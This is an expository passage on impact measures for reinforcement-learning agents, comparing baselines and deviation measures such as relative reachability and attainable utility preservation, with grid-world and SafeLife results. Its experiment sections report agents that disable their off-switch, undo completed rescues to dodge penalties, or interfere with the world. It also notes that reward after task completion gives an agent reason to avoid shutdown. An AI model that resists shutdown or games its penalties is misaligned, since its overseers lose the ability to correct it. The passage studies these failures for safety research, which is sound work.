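Three baselines are common. The starting-state baseline, which Weld and Etzioni's rules also use, is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until now but had done nothing at this step.

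The starting state and the inaction baseline are the same in a room where only the agent changes things. They differ once something changes by itself, so Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase falls off and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave it alone.

Suppose the episode lasts 20 steps, the vase would break at step 5, and β is 1. Let d be 1 when the vase is whole in one of the two states and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes the vase off at step 2. It then either leaves the vase on the floor or puts it back at step 4, in which case the vase breaks at step 7. The last two columns are for an agent that has a different job in the same room and earns nothing for moving the vase.

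| Baseline | Rescue the vase, leave it off | Rescue it, put it back | Other job: ignore the vase | Other job: take the vase off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 36 | −16 | 0 |
| Inaction | 34 | 48 | 0 | −16 |
| Stepwise, next state only | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with imagined continuations | 49 | 48 | 0 | −1 |

With the starting-state baseline, the rescuing agent behaves well, but the agent with the other job doesn't. If the vase breaks, that agent loses a point at each of the 16 steps from that moment, so it has a reason to take the vase off the belt even if the owner put it there to get rid of it. This behaviour is called interference. Turner and colleagues point out that this baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands.

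Krakovna and colleagues (2020) turn this into a formal test. They remove the task reward, leaving only the penalty or bonus for side effects. If any policy then scores higher than the default policy (for example, doing nothing), the agent has an incentive to interfere. In the table, ignoring the vase scores −16 and taking it off scores 0, so the starting-state baseline fails the test.

The inaction baseline passes, because the vase also breaks in the imagined world without the agent. But the agent that rescues the vase loses a point at every step from 5 to 20, because its vase is whole when the baseline vase is broken. If it puts the vase back, it keeps the 50 points and loses only two. Undoing the good results of a task like this is called offsetting.

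*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces this incentive to what designers reward. They tend to reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt, but rarely every consequence that made the task worth doing, such as the vase staying whole afterwards. The penalty then applies to those consequences with no reward to balance it. Leike and colleagues warned in 2017 that an agent might restore a bad default outcome after reaching its goal, or avoid pursuing the goal at all.

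With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for each change only once, at the step where it makes the change. Once the vase is on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent avoids no further penalty by putting it back.

### Why the agent has to imagine what happens next

A stepwise comparison of only the next state misses delayed effects. When the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. The agent therefore scores 50 whether or not it destroys the vase it has rescued.

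The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a continuation in which the agent does nothing more. The program simulates one continuation from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, then compares them. If the agent has just put the vase back, the vase breaks in one continuation and stays whole in the other, so the agent is penalized immediately. The last row of the table compares the final states of the two continuations. The agent loses a point for taking the vase off and another for putting it back.

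Designers also have to decide how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues compare the continuations at a single later step, so their method can miss effects that appear after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving less weight to more distant steps.

The continuations can greatly change the penalty. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Suppose d measures how much longer the agent could keep running, discounted by γ. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, a comparison without continuations gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second. With continuations, the waiting agent keeps doing nothing and shuts down, so the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for their γ of 0.996. One version of their agent, which learned without a model of its world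 and so had no continuations to compare, failed this test.

### Testing the baselines in grid worlds

Leike and colleagues first trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, with no penalty, for a million steps in each of their grid worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in the worlds where the two differ, as expected, since neither program had any mechanism for avoiding side effects.

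For the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with several deviation measures. They used a simple Q-learning agent, which explored for 9,000 episodes and then ran for 1,000 more without exploration. They rescaled the hidden score so that 1 means the desired behavior and 0 means the behavior the world was built to expose, and averaged it over 20 runs.

Their test for interference is set in a sushi restaurant. A dish rides along a belt toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty had no reason to prefer either route but usually left the dish alone, and it scored 0.8. An agent whose penalty combined the starting-state baseline with a measure of lost options knocked the dish off and scored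 0. Agents with any penalty that used the inaction or stepwise baseline scored close to 1.

One starting-state penalty avoided this problem by accident. It measured only how hard it was to return to the starting state. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent could never return and received the maximum penalty at every step. Because the penalty was constant, it gave the agent no reason to interfere or to be careful.

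In the conveyor-belt world, all the penalties with the starting-state or stepwise baseline worked well. With the inaction baseline, most penalties made the agent put the vase back on the belt. The exceptions were mainly those using measures that ignore reversible changes. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for the rescue and had nothing to offset. In the box world from Leike and colleagues, the results depended on the deviation measure and not on the baseline.

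These results favor the stepwise baseline, but the test conditions were generous. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a designer wouldn't have outside a test. They also gave the agent a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. The experiments therefore show which baselines can work with the right weight, but not how a designer would find it.

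The 2020 paper tested a bonus instead of a penalty. The agent earned extra reward for being able to complete other tasks later. Without a baseline, it interfered with the sushi in every episode, because the dish would be useful for some of those tasks. The researchers then used an imagined agent that did nothing from the start as the baseline, and gave no bonus for tasks that this agent could no longer complete. Interference fell to zero. When a neural network approximated the bonus, interference fell from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. In the other worlds, adding the baseline did not change the number of side effects. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in a world without chance, this method never gives an incentive to interfere.

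Researchers have also used the inaction baseline to judge agents from outside. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) measures damage in a game where patterns of green cells change by themselves. It compares the cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the game had run undisturbed, so the agent is not penalised for natural changes. Disturbing one pattern typically adds 4 to the damage score. The task reward ignores the green cells, so an agent can leave them alone without losing any reward.

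The box world is also still in use. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the safe route earns 43 points on both the visible and the hidden score, while the harmful route earns 45 on the visible score and 35 on the hidden one. The agent's description of the world never mentions safety, so it has to learn from experience that the harmful route is worse despite its two extra visible points.

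### When the agent ought to undo its work

Owners sometimes want offsetting, which the experiments counted as a fault. In the earlier example, a robot opens the front door on its way to the store and lets in the wind that knocks over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and continuations, the robot loses a point for opening the door because the vase will break. It loses this point whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so saving it by shutting the door would count as a second change and lose the robot another point. The robot therefore leaves the door open.

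With the inaction baseline, the real world is compared with one in which the robot never opened the door and the vase is whole. The robot would lose points for as long as the real vase was broken, so it shuts the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended in 2020 that the imagined inaction begin at the start of the episode, although their 2018 results had favored the stepwise baseline.

Krakovna gave a more alarming example in a post on the Alignment Forum the same year. An agent accelerates a car toward its destination, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent does something. The light ahead is red, and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and braking would probably bring a further penalty. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes the underlying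 problem as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on the task. Lindner and colleagues distinguish effects of steps toward the goal, such as an open door, from consequences of achieving it, such as an unbroken vase. The agent should close the door afterward but should not break the vase. None of the three baselines captures this distinction.

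One solution, suggested by Krakovna and colleagues, is to give the task reward in every state where the task is complete, instead of only once. In the belt example, suppose the owner gives the agent 2 points for each step the vase spends off the belt and uses the inaction baseline. Leaving the vase off earns 38 − 16 = 22 points, while putting it back earns 4 − 2 = 2. The agent now keeps the vase safe, and the same baseline would still make the agent shut the door.

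Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other damage in those states. Many tasks have no moment of completion, because the agent receives its reward bit by bit. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down. The last objection seems the most serious, since a one-time reward gave the agent no such reason after the rescue.

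Krakovna's post also describes a mixture of the inaction and stepwise baselines. The agent compares the world with one in which it has done nothing since it last received a task reward. After it takes the vase off the belt and collects its 50 points, the comparison restarts with the vase on the floor, so putting it back brings a penalty. Opening the door earns no reward, so the comparison doesn't restart and the robot still has a reason to shut the door. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the owner also rewarded the robot for each step toward the store, the comparison would restart just after it had opened the door, and the robot would lose that reason to shut it. The method still needs imagined continuations at each restart to catch delayed effects.

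Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise based on time. The agent chooses a plan for the next few steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. This gives it a reason to undo temporary changes, such as an open door, but not to reverse something it did long ago that other people may since have based decisions on. The agent could still rescue the vase and put it back within one period, and the comparison would not include damage that appears after the period. The proposal therefore limits offsetting but does not distinguish good offsetting from bad.

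They also describe a 2022 method by Griffin and colleagues that penalizes the agent at each step for the change in its distance from the baseline. These penalties add up to an amount that depends only on the final state, much like the potential-based rewards for leaving an environment alone. In the belt example with an inaction baseline and no discounting, the total penalty for leaving the vase off the belt would be one point instead of 16. Putting it back would bring no penalty, so the incentive to offset shrinks but does not disappear.

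Lindner and colleagues would prefer to identify the task's consequences directly. If the designer has a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, the program can look up everything that follows from reaching the goal. It then stops the agent from undoing those consequences but lets it undo other effects. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state. The designer would also need a good causal graph, which is hard to make for a real house.

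### The trouble with "do nothing"

Both the inaction and stepwise baselines assume that we know what doing nothing means. In the original grid worlds, the agent could only move left, right, up or down, so Krakovna and colleagues had to add an action that leaves it where it is. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier, in 2017, defined doing nothing as the agent never having been switched on, which can give a different baseline. A robot standing motionless in a doorway does nothing in one sense, but people have to walk around it.

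Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing can be dangerous. It is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but a program that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the program takes over from a person while the car is moving. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that the stepwise baseline can let an agent spill coffee in a car without penalty. On a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash, which would spill the coffee anyway.

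A better default for a car might be to follow the road, but someone has to specify it for driving, and it wouldn't help a robot in a chemical plant. Lindner and colleagues say that experts could design a safe policy for each task, but this takes time and isn't always possible. They regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for harm it did not cause. The coffee example favors a safe policy, because almost any damage can go undetected when compared with a disastrous default. But if the baseline describes a better world than the one the agent would otherwise leave behind, the agent has a reason to bring that world about, which can again lead to interference. The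 ordinary default is the better baseline in the sushi restaurant example, but plainly not in the car example.

The imagined continuations depend on the same assumption. If a robot jumps and the continuation has it do nothing from then on, it never prepares to land, so an ordinary jump looks like a fall. Lindner and colleagues suggest continuing with the agent's current policy instead. That would help with the jump, but the penalty would then depend on a policy that the agent is still using the penalty to learn.

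Chaotic environments cause another difficulty. A small movement can eventually change the weather, so the world after almost any action will differ greatly from the world after no action. The agent does nothing if β is large, but a small β may let it cause real damage, because the penalty can't distinguish that damage from harmless changes. Lindner and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed results of their actions.

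They propose, following Armstrong and Levinstein, comparing probabilities instead of two particular futures. The program would average over all the disturbances that don't come from the agent and measure how much the agent's actions change the chance of each outcome. If moving a chair doesn't change the chance of rain next month, the agent isn't penalized for the weather. In 2021 they knew of no method that had put this into practice.

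Comparing averages can miss most of an agent's effects, as an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase in the others. An agent that always stopped the person, but broke the vase itself in 10% of the other cases, would change the overall chance of a broken vase only from 10% to 9%. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare each run with what would have happened in that run without the agent's interference, if the person had made the same movements. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

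Even without chaos, the program has to predict a world that it can't observe. Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that errors in such predictions accumulate and are worst when the imagined inaction begins at the start of the episode. A stepwise comparison restarts from the latest state, while the inaction baseline drifts further from anything the agent has seen. They report no experiments, but the concern seems reasonable for a robot that works for months and then has to estimate what its owner's house would look like if it had never arrived.

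## How to measure the size of a disturbance

Once the designer has chosen a baseline, the program needs a deviation measure, a formula for how far the actual state is from that baseline. In the conveyor-belt example, d was 1 when the vase was whole in one state and broken in the other. Only someone who already cares about the vase would write that formula. A general measure has to count the broken vase as a deviation without including a term for vases.

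Counting differences, as the planner does with changed facts, gives the same result for a box slid along a corridor as for a box wedged in a corner. Researchers have proposed several better measures, but each misses something different.

### Comparing the world with the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a far more powerful machine in mind than a household robot. One of their examples is an AI that filters spam by shutting down the internet. They would give such an AI the utility function

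U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ is the weight on impact. The designer puts an upper limit on u but none on R, so success at the task can pay for only so much impact.

The baseline is a world in which the AI never started. The signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives that world a definite probability. X means that the signal gets through, and ¬X means that it doesn't.

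Any two such worlds will differ in the positions of their atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein ignore most of the detail. They describe each world w by a list of values V_w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values fall into the same cell. The impact is then the largest change in the probability of any cell:

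R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|, over all worlds w.

They want millions or billions of variables, so that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates the probabilities.

As with the weather, comparing probabilities leaves out effects that the AI couldn't have predicted. Suppose it makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. Making the breakfast still counts as low impact, because the AI couldn't have predicted that it would change the result.

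A broken vase in one house would change nothing on a list like this, so a measure built to detect a takeover would miss it. The maximum can also miss much larger changes. Suppose that, without the AI, the future falls into one of 1,000 cells, each with probability 0.001. With the AI on, it falls into one of 1,000 entirely different cells, each also with probability 0.001. The two sets of futures do not overlap, but R is only 0.001. If the AI forced the world into a single cell, R would be close to 1. The formula therefore detects an AI that brings about one particular outcome, but not one that changes everything and leaves the details to chance. This is a serious problem because, with billions of variables, almost every cell has a tiny probability. Adding up the differences over all cells would fix it, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

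The paper sketches several alternatives. One measures how much data an ideal observer would need from the world of, say, 50 years later to tell that the AI had been on. An AI that remade the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough. As written, this formula gives a higher number to an AI that is harder to detect, so a designer would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty. Another alternative compares how well the world serves many different utility functions with the AI on and off. The paper reports no experiments with any of these measures.

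### States that have become harder to reach

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018, for agents in much smaller worlds. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over all the agent's policies. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0.

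The unreachability penalty, 1 − reach(sₜ; s′ₜ), measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, however small. Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire therefore receive the same penalty, so if a robot has to break an egg, the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

Relative reachability instead looks at every state s and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

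d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′ₜ; s) − reach(sₜ; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. A state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

Suppose a robot can walk anywhere in a room of 100 vases, each whole or broken, and γ = 1, so a state counts as lost only if the robot can no longer reach it. While every vase is whole, the robot can reach any combination of whole and broken vases. When it breaks one, it loses every state in which that vase is whole, which is half of all states, so d = 0.5. Breaking a second raises d to 0.75, and breaking k of them gives 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from two, but d is already 0.999 after ten, so a robot that has broken ten has almost no reason to spare the other 90.

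The formula also weighs every state equally, whether it concerns an heirloom or a paper cup. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, with weights that an agent might learn from human feedback. They also point out that the measure counts the time needed to reach a state but not the expense. If the robot could replace the vase only by spending all of its owner's savings, the measure would still count the state with a whole vase as reachable.

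Penalizing an agent for losing empowerment, an older measure of its control over its future, would not be enough. If the agent in the sushi restaurant swapped the dish for a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, and the penalty would miss the lost dish. Relative reachability would register the loss, because the agent could no longer reach the states that contain the dish.

Computing the measure exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other state. A world with 1,000 states has about a million such pairs, so Krakovna and colleagues call the calculation impractical beyond simple grid worlds.

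### Goals that have become harder to achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*, looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue but has to remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

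penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Suppose our robot has three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the front door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Return to the charger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.8λ, where λ is a weight. If the detour reduces task reward by 0.1 and leaves the three values unchanged, the robot takes the detour when 0.8λ is greater than 0.1, or λ is greater than 0.125.

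The published versions rescale this sum. Turner and colleagues divide it by the total value after doing nothing, here 2.2, which raises the threshold for λ to 0.275. A later version divides by the number of goals, which raises it to 0.375. So you can't use one paper's λ in another paper's formula without adjusting for the different scaling.

The flower example is too easy because somebody had to think of a goal that needs the vase. Turner and colleagues instead chose auxiliary goals at random, giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They expected an agent's abilities to achieve different goals to rise and fall together. Spilled paint on a factory floor, for instance, hampers every goal that needs a clean floor, including goals nobody has written down. In a grid world with a crate, five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid trapping the crate. If the goals were unrelated,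 we would expect to need an enormous number before any of them resembled "don't have side effects".

Relative reachability is nearly a special case of attainable utility preservation. If the designer supplies one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and the agent can collect each reward only once, then the two measures use the same values. The only remaining difference is that relative reachability ignores gains.

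All these values describe what the agent itself can do. In Klassen and colleagues' example of the tall robot, an object on a high shelf is still within the robot's reach, so the penalty would be small even though a shorter person can no longer reach it. Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli add in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary values.

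### Why gains in ability count too

The vertical bars in the formula denote absolute values, so it penalizes the agent for becoming more able as well as less able. Suppose the robot copies a master key, and its three values rise from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 to 1 each. The changes are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, the same penalty as for breaking the vase. A measure that counts only losses would give a penalty of zero.

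This may look perverse, since the owner would hardly object to a robot that was better at arranging flowers. Turner and colleagues count gains because she also has to remain able to correct the robot. Suppose that if it does nothing, she will shut it down, which would reduce all three values to 0. If it disables its off-switch, it keeps values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Counting only losses, this costs nothing, because the robot has lost no ability. Counting changes in both directions, it costs 2.2. Money, access and extra running time help with almost any goal, so an agent that acquires them should show gains on almost any list of auxiliary goals, even a random one. (A capable agent may find ways to gain power without changing these numbers, which is a separate difficulty.)

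Two sets of experiments support this reasoning. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch world, agents penalized for both gains and losses left the switch alone, provided that the designers had also chosen a suitable baseline. An otherwise identical agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in this world when they used the inaction baseline.

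The formula can't distinguish a dangerous gain from a useful one. If a robot clears a blocked doorway and its ability to reach the next room rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it receives a penalty of 0.4, even if clearing the doorway was its task. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising changes in both directions can get in the way of desirable change more than penalising losses alone. The same formula is likely to discourage a robot from repairing things, teaching people, or building tools for later use.

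### Rewarding the ability to do a later task

The bonus that Krakovna and colleagues tested in 2020 follows from a simple assumption: once the agent has finished its present task, somebody may give it another in the same place. A broken vase matters because the next task may be to put flowers in it. In a world without chance, the bonus in state s is

bonus(s) = β·D(s)·Σ F(i)·γ^Nᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. The factor D(s) is 1 if the present task is over and 1 − γ otherwise, which treats 1 − γ as the chance that it ends now. The researchers made every state of the world an equally likely next goal.

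When the program adds the imagined idle agent as a baseline, the exponent becomes the larger of the two agents' step counts. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the imagined agent needs three steps to complete the later task. If the real agent needs five, the task contributes 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 instead of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If the real agent needs one, the task still contributes 0.73, so the agent gains nothing by becoming more capable.

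Krakovna and colleagues show that, in deterministic environments, this method produces the same incentives as relative reachability, so gains should not affect it either. If an agent that did nothing would shut down, the imagined agent can't complete any later task. The bonus is then zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to leave the off-switch alone. The 2020 experiments did not include an off-switch.

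A measure based on later tasks also misses harm that is over by the time the task ends. A robot that drills all night and keeps the household awake may leave every later task as easy as before.

The possibility of an unknown later task gives a clearer reason for preserving options. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and concludes that in the meantime it should stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. It then matters a good deal which objectives are plausible. Treating every state as equally likely to be the later goal was a convenient starting point, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution from people.

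### Comparisons in grid worlds

Relative reachability and attainable utility performed better than plain unreachability in the box world from Leike and colleagues. Even the safe route is irreversible there, because the agent can push the box back but ends up on the other side of it. In the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline, meaning that the agent pushed the box into the corner, while the other two measures scored close to 1.

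Turner and colleagues tested variants of their method in five small worlds. The agent had 20 steps to earn one point, and a hidden score deducted two points if the agent caused the side effect. The planning agents looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. They used 30 random auxiliary goals, whose values another agent had learned over 6,000 episodes. Relative reachability counted only losses and used the inaction baseline.

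| Agent | Traps a crate | Bumps into a person | Disables off-switch | Undoes a rescue | Interferes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline | no | no | no | no | no |
| AUP, losses only | no | no | yes | no | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | no | no | no | yes | no |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| No penalty | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

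Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, the same two that AUP failed when it used relative reachability's baseline or its rule of penalizing only losses. Turner and colleagues therefore expect that relative reachability would pass all five with AUP's baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses. So the results support those two choices more than they support using goals instead of states.

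The two groups got different results for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that it always protected the off-switch, but they tuned the weight for each penalty. The table above uses a fixed weight of 0.67, and Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state agent protected the off-switch only at weights above 1. The choice of weight may therefore explain the difference.

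To test the future-task bonus, Krakovna and colleagues added a harder puzzle in which an agent collects coins among boxes. A collected coin disappears, so the task itself is irreversible. The agent can save time by pushing boxes where nobody can retrieve them. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Agent | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
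| No bonus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future-task bonus, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future-task bonus, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A bonus for reversibility worked only when the agent could finish the task reversibly. The exact future-task bonus worked wherever the researchers could compute it, but the program ran out of memory with just three boxes. The neural network could run with three boxes, but its agent still ruined about one box per episode.

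### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states instead of the dozens in earlier grid worlds. SafeLife adds an agent to Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive, and small changes can spread unpredictably. No cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them at this scale.

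Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. In three, the agent earns reward for keeping gray cells in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red cells. The hidden score is the previous section's measure of damage to green cells.

Random rewards over billions of states would have taken far too long to learn, so the researchers generated a single auxiliary goal in another way:

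1. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. A neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress each view into one number, from which it could roughly reconstruct the view. That number became the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation.
4. It then learned the real task, usually over 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing that ability. The weight λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

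The researchers compared this agent with one trained with the same method, PPO, but without a penalty. They trained both on sets of eight random levels and averaged the results over several sets and random seeds.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO's | AUP's reward, relative to PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
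| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A third agent was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the two tasks with the weakest AUP results, it caused less damage than AUP but earned less reward. The agent causes most of the changes in those levels, so a count of changed cells is close to the hidden score. Where new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered and usually earned no reward. The case for AUP therefore rests on its ability to complete tasks and on its results in the one task where the world changes by itself.

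Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance. AUP sometimes earned more reward than PPO, so this needn't hold for the imperfect policies that agents learn. The AUP researchers suspect that the penalty unintentionally guided learning toward the task.

It isn't clear why a single meaningless number worked so well. The researchers think that destroying a pattern reduces an agent's ability to achieve most goals, so the loss can be detected using almost any one goal. If so, adding more goals should help, or at least do no harm. But agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did poorly, even though adding goals had reduced side effects in the small grid worlds.

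The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and results varied between sets of levels. When every episode used a new level, AUP did more damage than on eight familiar ones, though still less than PPO. The penalty does nothing to stop the agent from breaking things while it is still learning.

Impact measures seem to have had little testing at a larger scale since. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, as did Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), impact measures still apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require an agent to observe the full state of its world. An agent that works in an office or on the internet sees only a small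 part of what it affects.

### Toxic and harmless waste

Lindner and colleagues object that all these measures capture only the size of a change, while people care whether the change is good or bad. Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases beyond what an idle plant would release.

Suppose the plant can use either of two reactions, each worth 10 points, and λ is the weight on each tonne released. The first reaction releases two tonnes of poison and scores 10 − 2λ. The second releases five tonnes of oxygen and scores 10 − 5λ. The AI chooses the poison at any weight between 0 and 5 and shuts the plant at any weight above 5, so no positive weight makes it choose the oxygen. The AI would also lose points for cheaply removing carbon dioxide from the air, since that too is a change.

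Attainable utility could be a better measure than mass, which is crude. If one auxiliary goal were to catch fish in the river, poison might lower its value from 0.9 to 0.1, while oxygen in the air would not change it. Lindner and colleagues accept that a designer can express her values this way, but she then has to choose auxiliary goals that cover everything she cares about. She can leave out the river as easily as she could when writing the original reward. Choosing the goals at random avoids that work but doesn't ensure that poison will score worse than oxygen.

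Turner and colleagues have a partial answer, because *Conservative Agency* aims to keep mistakes correctable, not to prevent all harm. They picture a designer who gives the agent a reward, watches what it does and then corrects the reward. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, she can fix that in the next round, but she can't if the robot has wrecked the machinery. For this purpose, lost options are a reasonable stand-in for serious harm. The answer covers permanent damage to a river, but not poison that makes people ill for a month and then washes away.

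Other replies use information about what people value. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those tasks as its auxiliary goals when it starts a more ambitious job. It would then be penalized for breaking vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without a separate rule for each. Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent should learn from the state in which it finds the world. If there are intact vases in a busy room, people must have taken care to avoid them. Lindner and colleagues themselves suggest treating a large penalty as a reason to ask the designer, particularly when the task reward is also high. The agent in the chemical plant could then describe both reactions and let a person choose. This seems the most practical reply, provided that the penalty is large whenever something is badly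 wrong. In the example, though, the poison has the smaller penalty, so an agent with a threshold between the two would ask only about the oxygen.

### Choosing the weight

The penalty also needs a weight, λ, and Lindner and colleagues object that there is no principled way to set it. The agent does damage if λ is too small and does nothing useful if it is too large. The right λ also depends on the scale of the task reward, so a designer who multiplies every task reward by ten must multiply λ by ten to get the same behavior.

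Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight λ as how strongly the designer suspects that her reward function is wrong. This is a sensible guide to whether to raise or lower λ, but it doesn't give a specific value. They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this procedure and thought it unsafe, because the AI might do nothing through a million reductions and then become dangerous at the next one, without ever being both safe and useful.

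The vase example shows how this can happen. Suppose reaching B is worth 1, and any trip changes the robot's auxiliary values by 0.2, perhaps because it drains the battery. Breaking the vase adds 0.8. The straight route then scores 1 − λ, and standing still scores 0. If the detour reduces the reward by 0.1, going round scores 0.9 − 0.2λ, so the robot goes round at any λ from 0.125 to 4.5. A designer who lowers λ gradually will find this range easily. If the detour reduces the reward by 0.8, going round scores 0.2 − 0.2λ. The robot then stands still when λ is above 1 and takes the straight route when λ is below 1. No weight makes it go round, so a designer who lowers λ gradually will see the robot break the vase the first time it moves.

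Finishing a task can by itself have the same effect. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, the episode ended when the agent reached the goal, so it could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The rescaled penalty was then exactly 1. With a penalty weight of λ, reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished.

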